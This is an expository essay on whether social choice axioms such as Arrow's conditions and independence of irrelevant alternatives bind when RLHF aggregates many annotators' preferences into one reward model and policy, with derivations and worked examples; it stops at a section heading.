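# Which Social Choice Axioms Bind When an AI Aggregates Many Users' Preferences

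## How many people's judgments become one model's behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of a language model's outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. People often disagree about which output is better, but the training turns their judgments into one model's behaviour. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Economists and mathematicians built the field around elections and committees. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, is that no method of combining rankings can meet a certain short list of conditions, or axioms, each of which looks reasonable. Whether such results apply to a language model depends on what the training does with people's judgments.

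RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which covers everything after a model has learned to predict text from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers also teach the model the format of questions and answers, and train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. RLHF covers style and the preferences that are hard to write down, where disagreement between people matters most. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF for alignment and disclose little about how they run it.

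### From a choice between two responses to a reward

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, here called the base model. It generates two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, who may be a paid labeller or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the training kept only which response the annotator favoured.

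The next step turns choices into numbers. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some quality $r(x,y)$, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

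Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift doesn't change the trained model either.

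Nobody observes rewards directly, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until its numbers predict the recorded choices as well as possible. This is the reward model. For a comparison in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the penalty for a bad prediction, or loss, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

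and training makes the average of this loss over all comparisons as small as it can. A gap of 3 in the right direction incurs a loss of about 0.05, while the same gap in the wrong direction incurs about 3.05. The reward model takes the prompt and the response as its inputs. Who made the comparison is not among them.

Either a person or another AI model can make the comparisons. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a judgment by an AI model at less than a cent. Developers use both, in undisclosed proportions. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges using a written list of principles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not remove the problem of disagreement, because people still have to agree on the list and on what to do when its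 principles conflict.

### From the reward to the model's behaviour

A language model does not hold one fixed response to each prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one, and this assignment, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is its policy. The last stage of RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the base model's policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

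The KL divergence in the second term measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. (Some writers, including Halpern and colleagues, use $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient.) The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

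This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. In words, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its scaled reward.

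Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. Usually, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to favour those that score well. Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy, so developers don't need a separate reward model. Both methods have the same target, so most of the social choice analysis applies to both.

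### Where the disagreement goes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of annotators disagreeing over two responses to a user who asks which ways of physically disciplining a pet are acceptable. One response rejects physical discipline altogether, and the other lists some methods. The paper does not report how many annotators preferred each response, so suppose that 60 of 100 prefer the rejection and 40 prefer the list.

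If the reward model can give these two responses any scores, the average loss for a gap of $\Delta$ in favour of the rejection is $-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.41. The 40 dissenters still affect the scores at this stage, since the gap would be larger without them. If the base model gives both responses equal probability, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives the rejection 60% of the time and the list 40%, which reproduces the split. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the rejection appears 98% of the time. Developers choose $\beta$ to control drift from the base model, but it also affects how much a 40% minority counts.

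Many pipelines lose the minority's judgments before this point, because they collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, the reward model then trains on a target of 100% instead of 60%, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses' rewards becomes. Other pipelines discard the contested pairs. For example, the public release of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of annotators' ratings, left out the examples with the most disagreement.

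Zhang and colleagues recovered those examples and added a second dataset called MultiPref. Setting aside pairs on which annotators had at most slight preferences, they found opposed choices on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The gap between the scores that reward models gave the two responses was about as wide on contested pairs as on uncontested ones. One large public reward model gave its higher-scoring response an 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% where most of them had called a tie. The pattern was weaker but still present in models that they trained on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. Real reward models therefore probably produce wider gaps on contested pairs than the calculation above suggests, in which a 60–40 split yields a small gap.

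Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the split means, because two different populations could have produced it. In the first, all 100 annotators think the rejection is slightly better, but each has a 40% chance of clicking the other response through haste or doubt. In the second, 60 people firmly oppose physical discipline and 40 firmly think that some of it is fine. If each person makes a single comparison, the data and the reward gap are the same in both cases. In the first population, a policy that gives the rejection 98% of the time serves everybody, and collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to their shared view. In the second, the same policy almost never gives 40 people the response they would choose, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the split more precise.

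The statistical methods of RLHF assume the first population. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes them as assuming that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it up to noise. The evidence is against this as a general rule. When Zhang and colleagues sorted contested pairs by hand, errors in a response played a part in only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other, while more than three quarters involved things like length, technical level or an ambiguous request. The sorting required judgment, and the sorters agreed only moderately. Most of these disagreements are mild conflicts of taste, in which someone who wanted a shorter answer, for example, has not lost much.

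Annotators can disagree even when their values don't conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which the same people, asked the same question months later, gave nearly unrelated answers. Some annotators have no view and choose only because the task requires it. Others interpret the question differently: one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's analysis of a dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency can be detected only when a dataset contains several related judgments by the same person, and even then a misread question can go unnoticed because the person may misread it the same way every time. Isolated comparisons are therefore seldom enough to determine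 whether a split reflects noise or conflicting values.

Conflict matters most when the two sides have unequal stakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Perhaps 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but a few never learn how they could afford college. The paper calls the annotator's income "hidden context" because it affects the annotator's choice but is not available to the reward model. It proves that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

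Research on pluralistic alignment aims to make models reflect this kind of disagreement instead of averaging it out. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise its proposals, which include fitting rewards to individual people, learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of the single number that RLHF learns, and showing openly which values a response trades off against each other.

### How far RLHF resembles an election

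If the training already amounts to a voting rule, we can reasonably judge it as one. In an election, each voter submits a ballot, typically a ranking of the candidates, and a rule turns the ballots into a result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a social welfare function, which ranks all the candidates, from a social choice function, which picks one winner. Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, with 23 voters and three candidates, three reasonable rules each elect a different candidate. Axioms let us choose between rules without first deciding who ought to win.

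Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare voting with RLHF, and the resemblance is partial. An election has a fixed and usually short list of candidates, while the possible responses to a prompt are unlimited and annotators judge only a sample of them. The sample also depends on the model being trained, because developers get better results from comparisons of its own recent outputs.

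Annotators also differ from the voters in social choice theory, which commonly assumes a fixed electorate in which everyone ranks every candidate. Each annotator makes only a few of the endless possible comparisons, few annotators see any given response, and those few may not resemble the people who will use the model. The data therefore contain no complete rankings, which the classic theorems take as input. At most, we can suppose that annotators would produce them if asked.

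An election produces one or a few winners, but RLHF has to produce a way to score responses that nobody has judged, much like grading candidates who have not yet stood. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores must generalise to new prompts and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Dai and Fleisig distinguish generalising from aggregating, and observe that RLHF research had focused almost entirely on generalising. That is reasonable if annotators broadly agree. If they do not, a reward model can predict the average choice on new responses very accurately and still combine people's views in a way that few of them would accept. Users also interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and a property of the scores can be lost between the two.

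Because of these differences, an impossibility theorem about elections does not automatically apply here. It is still relevant, because people still disagree and one policy still results. Dai and Fleisig argue that the desirable axioms depend heavily on the decision at hand. Three questions can help test which axioms are desirable for a given decision.

1. Are the axiom's premises true here? An axiom may presuppose full rankings, a fixed list of candidates or a single winner.
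2. Is it worth having here? The answer can vary from prompt to prompt. What people should want from a rule that picks the clearest explanation of a maths problem may differ from what they should want when the topic is a conspiracy theory.
3. What does dropping it cost, and who pays? The theorems show that some condition on the list has to go, and if one of them can go at little cost, the impossibility is harmless.

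An axiom binds only if the answers to all three questions count in its favour. "Binds" has its economic sense here: a constraint binds when meeting it forces somebody to give up something they wanted. Resolvability, the condition that a voting rule should never end in a tie, fails on the first question. It matters a great deal when one person must take office, but a model can give two equally good responses equally often, so developers lose nothing by ignoring it.

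## Arrow's theorem, premise by premise

To apply Arrow's theorem to RLHF, fix one prompt, a finite set of responses to it and a finite group of two or more annotators. Suppose that each annotator could rank all the responses, perhaps with ties. A profile is a list of these rankings, one per annotator, and an aggregation rule turns profiles into collective rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on such a rule:

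1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile, whatever rankings the annotators have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. In particular it is transitive, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
3. Unanimity: if every annotator strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every annotator ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, the two collective rankings also agree on A against B.
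5. No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that with three or more responses, no rule meets all five.

With only two responses, majority vote meets them all. To see how it goes wrong with three, suppose that three responses have these scores:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
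| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

One annotator cares only about accuracy and ranks the three responses A, C, B. Another cares only about warmth and ranks them B, A, C. The third cares only about brevity and ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. Majority vote therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking, so it fails the second condition. This is one of 2,197 possible profiles, since each annotator can rank three responses in 13 ways, counting ties. Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule also fails at least one of the conditions.

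### How four of the conditions produce a dictator

A group of annotators is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the people outside it prefer. A group that is decisive for every pair is simply called decisive. Unanimity makes the group of all annotators decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups within it until one person is left. The version below follows *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022), which takes it from the economist Amartya Sen.

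The first step shows that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs. Suppose group G is decisive for A over B, and consider any profile in which everyone in G prefers A to some third response C. Now suppose only B moves, so that members of G rank it between A and C and everyone else ranks it above C. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must also give a result for this new profile. That result ranks A above B, because G is decisive for that pair, and B above C, by unanimity. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. Nobody's ranking of A against C changed when B moved, so by IIA the original profile also gives A above C, and G is decisive for A over C. A mirror-image argument, which moves A instead, shows that G is decisive for C over B, and repeating the two moves reaches every pair.

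The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. We split such a group, G, into two parts, G1 and G2. If G1 is decisive for A over C, the first step makes it decisive for every pair, so G1 is the smaller group. If not, there is some profile in which all of G1 prefers A to C but the collective ranking puts C above A or level with it. We keep everyone's ranking of A against C from that profile, and place B so that all of G ranks A above B and all of G2 ranks C above B. Everyone outside G2 can rank B against C either way. By IIA, the collective ranking still puts C at least level with A. It puts A above B because G is decisive, so by transitivity it puts C above B. Only the members of G2 had to prefer C to B, so G2 is decisive for C over B and, by the first step, for every pair.

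Because the number of annotators is finite, repeated splitting ends with a decisive group of one. That annotator is a dictator, which contradicts the fifth condition.

The proof relies heavily on IIA, which lets us rearrange the rest of a profile while holding one comparison fixed, and so extend a group's power from one pair to the next. It also assumes that profiles contain only rankings, so two annotators who both prefer A to C count as identical on that pair, even if one cares far more than the other. Each step involves only three responses, which matters for the kind of preferences that researchers usually assume in RLHF.

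### Mishra's argument and the replies

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. If a developer's rule for combining annotators' rankings meets unanimity, IIA and transitivity, a single annotator determines every decision. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for aligning a model by democratic means. In one example from the paper, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting first places elects output 2. Dropping the output with the fewest first places and counting again elects output 1, by 55 to 45. Two companies could therefore collect the same judgments and train different models, so Mishra wants developers to publish the rule they use.

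The other half of the argument uses Sen's 1970 theorem, often called the liberal paradox. Sen thought that some choices are a person's own business. If you would rather have pink walls than white ones, society should let you, even if most people would like your walls to be white. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of alternatives over which their own preference decides, meaning that society does not choose the one they like less. Sen proved that no rule for choosing among alternatives can meet both minimal liberalism and unanimity on every profile. The proof uses neither IIA nor transitivity, so weakening those conditions does not avoid the result.

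Mishra's example has three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. In the example as printed, B decides both protected pairs, so output 2 wins and there is no contradiction. The contradiction appears if A instead decides between 1 and 2, which eliminates 2, while B still decides between 2 and 3, which eliminates 3. Both annotators prefer 3 to 1, so unanimity eliminates 1, leaving no output to choose. Mishra infers that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" and that developers should instead build models for particular groups of users.

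This goes further than either theorem allows. Each shows that any rule fails some condition on at least one profile, which does not support Mishra's other claim, that a model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user. The rights in Sen's theorem also need a private sphere. If a model gives everybody the same answer about the party, it is hard to see why one annotator should have the final say between two versions of it. Such rights make more sense when each user receives separate responses, but then the conflict arises only if some people care what other people's chatbots tell them. If everyone cares only about their own responses, giving each person their favourite satisfies both conditions.

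Dai and Fleisig call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as showing that democracy by direct public input is untenable. They instead restate the conditions for RLHF and keep the ones that matter there. In their version of unanimity, for example, agreement must carry over to responses and annotators absent from the training data, and developers can ignore differences in reward below some margin. They also separate preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must apply to all users.

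Conitzer and colleagues reply more specifically. They accept the theorem and conclude from the decades of research after it that a rule based on rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. Many rules do this, including several in common use. Democratic aggregation therefore requires accepting that the collective ranking of two responses sometimes depends on a third. This seems the better answer to Mishra because it identifies which condition must be weakened. Mishra's point about disclosure still holds, since reasonable rules disagree and developers choose between them, whether or not they think of it as a choice.

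Since then, researchers have largely moved from asking whether democratic RLHF is possible to asking which conditions a particular training method violates. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024), for example, tests standard reward learning against unanimity and a majority condition. The closest successor to Arrow's result is Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which proves an impossibility theorem for rules that learn from a sample of the population. It adapts the first step of the proof above by counting a group as decisive if the probability that it gets its way approaches 1 as the sample grows. Sampling people's preferences instead of collecting all of them therefore does not by itself avoid impossibility.

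The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls Arrow-style impossibilities "suggestive but not directly dispositive" in this setting. That is fair for a deployed model's behavior, but it seems too cautious for a reward model's ranking, since we can check whether that ranking meets Arrow's premises.

### The premises in RLHF

*Three or more responses.* Annotators see two responses at a time, but the reward model scores every response, so its ranking covers far more than three. Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to answer a request or refuse it, and majority vote is then hard to fault. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that with two options and an odd number of voters, majority vote is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never makes an option lose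 because it gained support. But both refusals and answers can be worded in many ways, so few prompts leave only two options.

An open-ended set of possible responses doesn't avoid Arrow's result either, even though his theorem assumes a fixed list of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, for recurring elections, that if no good method exists even for one fixed list, then presumably none exists for a series of lists.

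*Ordinal input, with no comparison between people.* Standard training data omit strength of preference, as the premise requires. The lack of full rankings doesn't put RLHF outside the theorem, because having less information can't make the problem easier. If we had everyone's full rankings, we could still run any training method that uses only some comparisons by deleting the ones it doesn't use. The method would then be an aggregation rule of the kind Arrow studied.

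A better objection is that choices are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers A may pick B fairly often, so how often they choose each option can carry some information about how strongly they prefer it. This would not have persuaded Arrow, who thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, however well we measured each. Sen later extended the framework to utilities that are comparable between people. But a standard comparison doesn't put two annotators on a common scale, so this premise holds at least for the part of the data that reflects rankings.

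*A transitive collective ranking.* A reward is a single number, so ranking responses by reward cannot produce a cycle. Halpern and colleagues point out that this imposes a transitive ranking on the data even when the majority preferences contain a cycle. Requiring transitivity only for strict preferences, and not for ties, does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that the rules satisfying Arrow's other conditions are then all oligarchies, in which a certain group gets its way when it agrees and each member can veto any strict preference. An oligarchy of all annotators would be fair, but one dissenter among thousands would be enough to leave two responses tied.

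*Unanimity.* If every response can have its own score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores and so respects unanimous preferences. A reward model that ties the scores of different responses together can violate them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that perfect agreement is rare in a large pool of annotators. They think the condition matters more in methods like Constitutional AI, where the "voters" are a few written principles.

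*IIA.* Bradley–Terry training breaks this condition, because a response's Borda score depends on which other responses annotators compare it with.

*No dictator.* The reward model has no information about who made a comparison, so no annotator has special standing. The condition is easy to satisfy, and Mishra observes that even a rule giving all the power to two annotators would pass. It also doesn't govern who becomes an annotator, and Mishra reports that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 who agreed with its researchers. If principles take the place of voters, an idea that Conitzer and colleagues discuss, the condition may not be worth having. A dictator would then be a principle that overrides all the others, and a developer might want a rule against helping to build weapons to do that.

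### Whether annotators could have any ranking

The remaining premise, unrestricted domain, looks like the most promising one to attack. Arrow adopted it because we choose an aggregation rule before we know what people prefer, so the rule has to work for any preferences they might have. He did not think the premise was always appropriate. A rule for dividing a pie among selfish people, for example, does not need to handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

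Developers are close to the situation Arrow had in mind, because they choose a training method before applying it to a vast range of prompts. On some prompts they can predict part of people's rankings, for instance that nearly everyone will put a correct proof above an incorrect one. The question is whether people's rankings follow a strong enough pattern, even where they disagree, for some rule to meet the other four conditions.

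Single-peaked preferences are the classic example of such a pattern. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the responses along one line, the same line for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. Length could work like this. One annotator might like a 50-word answer best, another a 200-word answer and a third an 800-word answer, but nobody who likes 50 words best would prefer 800 to 200. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority vote always yields a ranking. The median voter's favourite ranks first. It beats any shorter answer because the median voter and everyone who likes longer answers form a majority, and it beats any longer answer for the same reason in reverse.

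The three annotators who wanted accuracy, warmth and brevity do not fit this pattern. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no arrangement of the alternatives makes the preferences behind a majority cycle of this kind single-peaked. This is because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of any three responses on a line last, but each of the three responses in the example is somebody's last choice.

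Responses to a real prompt might lie on one line if they differ only in length or only in formality. But Zhang and colleagues traced disagreements to several kinds of difference, and two responses often differ in more than one way. Political scientists have found some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, but annotators normally work alone.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies a different aggregation problem in AI, ranking models across many benchmarks, with metrics in the role of voters. It rejects the unrestricted domain as unreasonable for that problem and considers single-peaked and other restricted domains in which meaningful aggregation becomes possible. Such restrictions are plausible for metrics, since a model that does well on one reasoning test tends to do well on the next, but people's tastes in responses have no such common cause.

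#### Preferences linear in a fixed set of features

Much of the recent theory assumes a different restriction, which Ge and colleagues introduced as the linear social choice model. Each response $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of $d$ numbers that is the same for all annotators. Each annotator $i$ has their own list of weights $\theta_i$, one per feature, and prefers responses with a higher weighted sum $\langle \theta_i, \phi(y)\rangle$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of linear social choice whenever utilities have this form. Linear social choice resembles one way of building a reward model, in which developers keep a language model's embedding (the vector it uses to represent a text) fixed and train only a final linear layer.

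Requiring rewards to be linear can rule out most rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible.

With enough features, though, it excludes nothing. Take $m$ responses with feature vectors $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$. They are affinely independent if none of the differences $\phi_2-\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m-\phi_1$ is a weighted sum of the others. In that case the equations

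$$\langle \theta, \phi_j - \phi_1 \rangle = t_j, \qquad j = 2, \dots, m$$

have a solution $\theta$ for any numbers $t_2, \dots, t_m$ we like. Each $t_j$ is the amount by which response $j$ beats response 1, so by choosing these numbers we can put the responses in any order at all. For three responses, affine independence just means that they do not lie on a line, and Hollender and Kraiczy use this case in their analysis. In general it requires at least $m-1$ features, and with that many, vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution have it with probability 1. An embedding with 4,000 dimensions leaves room for 4,001 such responses. If we want to know whether people could rank five or ten responses in any order, the assumption of linear preferences makes no difference unless those responses have an unusual arrangement.

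If the responses far outnumber the features, most rankings become impossible. With two features, each pair of responses changes order twice as the weight vector turns through a full circle. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings can occur. Arrow's theorem still holds under this restriction. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) states the theorem with a weaker domain condition, which requires only that, for any three alternatives, every combination of individual rankings of those three be possible. That is enough because each step of the proof rearranges only three responses. Two features satisfy this condition as long as no three of the responses lie on a line.

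Linearity avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if we also restrict the weights. Suppose that only accuracy and brevity matter and that everybody values both. Annotators then differ only in how much accuracy they would trade for brevity, and we can order them by that rate. For any two responses, the annotators who prefer one of them are all at the same end of the order. If the number of annotators is odd, the middle annotator is always in the majority (setting ties aside), so majority vote reproduces that person's ranking and cannot produce a cycle. The middle annotator is not a dictator, because who is in the middle changes with the profile.

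A third quality is enough to undo this. In the example of accuracy, warmth and brevity, the cycle arose even though nobody disliked any of the three, and it remains if each annotator gives a little weight to the other two. People judge real responses on many more qualities, and they want opposite things on some of them, such as length or bluntness. So the domain premise probably holds for most prompts on which people disagree. The theorem requires only that troublesome profiles be possible, even if they are rare in practice.

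### What the theorem settles

Arrow's theorem therefore applies to the ranking that a reward model learns from comparisons, so at least one condition must fail for some profile. The training method determines which one, so studying annotators' preferences more closely will not reveal it. Bradley–Terry training with a free score for each response keeps the ranking transitive, satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate IIA. Training on the judgments of one trusted annotator could satisfy IIA, but would make that annotator a dictator. A method that works directly from majority preferences between pairs, with no reward, can also satisfy IIA, but without producing a ranking.

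## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Two different conditions go by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and work on RLHF uses both. Arrow's condition concerns the collective ranking of two responses. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the other in 1959, and it concerns how often people choose things. It requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to be the same whatever else is on offer. This holds if every response has a fixed score $r$ and people choose from any set $S$ of responses with probability

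$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}}$$

When $S$ contains two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so anyone who trains a reward model in the standard way assumes Luce's condition.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that the assumption is false for text, because almost any message has others that mean the same. In its example, half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat". Adding "feline" should draw people only from "cat" and leave "dog" with half. Luce's condition instead requires "dog" and "cat" to stay equally likely, and since "feline" is as good as "cat", each message gets a third. The trained policy can have the same fault. If the three messages have equal rewards and equal probability under the base model, the policy outputs "cat" or "feline" two thirds of the time, even though the population is evenly split.

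A training method can assume Luce's condition and still violate Arrow's. Luce's formula takes the scores as given, but developers have to estimate them, and the estimates for A and B depend on every comparison in the data, including those with C. If annotators' pooled choices satisfied Luce's condition, then with enough data the fitted gap between A and B would equal the log odds of A over B, whichever other responses the data contained. But when annotators have different tastes, their pooled choices generally don't fit any single set of scores, even if each person's own choices do. The fitted scores are then a compromise among all the comparisons, so comparisons with C can affect the gap between A and B.

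### Why the reward follows the Borda score

We can work out exactly what the compromise is. Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw responses to compare. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a response as preferred to itself half the time. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of this share over opponents, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[P(y \succ z)]$. Suppose that every response can have its own reward and that there are enough comparisons to pin down every share. Training then minimises

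$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$. Collecting the terms that contain $r(y)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the best-fitting rewards $r^*$ this is zero for every response that developers ever draw, so

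$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for it. Training makes these averages agree, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$, so the Borda score of $y$ is $f(r^*(y))$. Because $f$ is strictly increasing and the same for all responses, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

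The proof requires the best-fitting rewards to be finite, which fails if, for example, one response wins every comparison. Developers can prevent this by penalising large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that a penalty on squared rewards adds a term proportional to $r^*(y)$ to the right side. The right side still increases strictly with the reward, so the rewards rank the responses in Borda order.

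Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in 1929 while studying how to score tournaments. Zermelo and several people who rediscovered the equation assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. The ranking result doesn't depend on that assumption, so it also applies when annotators disagree.

### Five annotators and a third response

Suppose that three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Everyone compares every pair. Against the other two responses, A wins an average share of 0.6, B wins 0.7 and C wins 0.2. If we set the reward of B to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. These are the shares that they predict:

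| Comparison | Share of annotators | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B first, although three of the five prefer A. If we remove C from the data and retrain, A leads B by 0.41, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition does not cover removing a response, because it compares two profiles over the same list. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gets around this by treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. In this example, if the two dissenters move C to the bottom, so that they rank B over A over C, then A wins an average share of 0.8 and B wins 0.7. No annotator has changed how they rank A against B, but the collective ranking of the two has reversed, so Arrow's condition fails. C's reward now falls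 without limit, and the gap between A and B approaches the same 0.41.

The policy amplifies the change. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a base model that assigns all three equal probability, the policy trained with C gives B more than 20 times as often as A, while the one trained without C gives A about 58 times as often as B. The example also shows how the two conditions differ. Removing C from the training data reverses the odds, but if the developer trains with C and only later blocks it with a filter, the odds of B over A stay above 20 to 1, as Luce's condition requires.

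*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a reversal of this kind by training policies on synthetic preferences. When the only options were R and B, the RLHF policy almost never chose R, which most of the simulated people liked less than B. Once G was added as a third option, the policy almost always chose R.

The same experiment tested a method that aims for a maximal lottery, a way of choosing a response at random that no other way beats by majority on average. The method chose B nearly every time, with or without G, and the paper concludes that such methods satisfy IIA. This holds if the lottery never picks the added response, since removing that response cannot make the lottery lose to anything. But it can fail when majority preferences form a cycle. If majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery picks each a third of the time, but if C is removed,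 it picks A every time.

#### Majority labels

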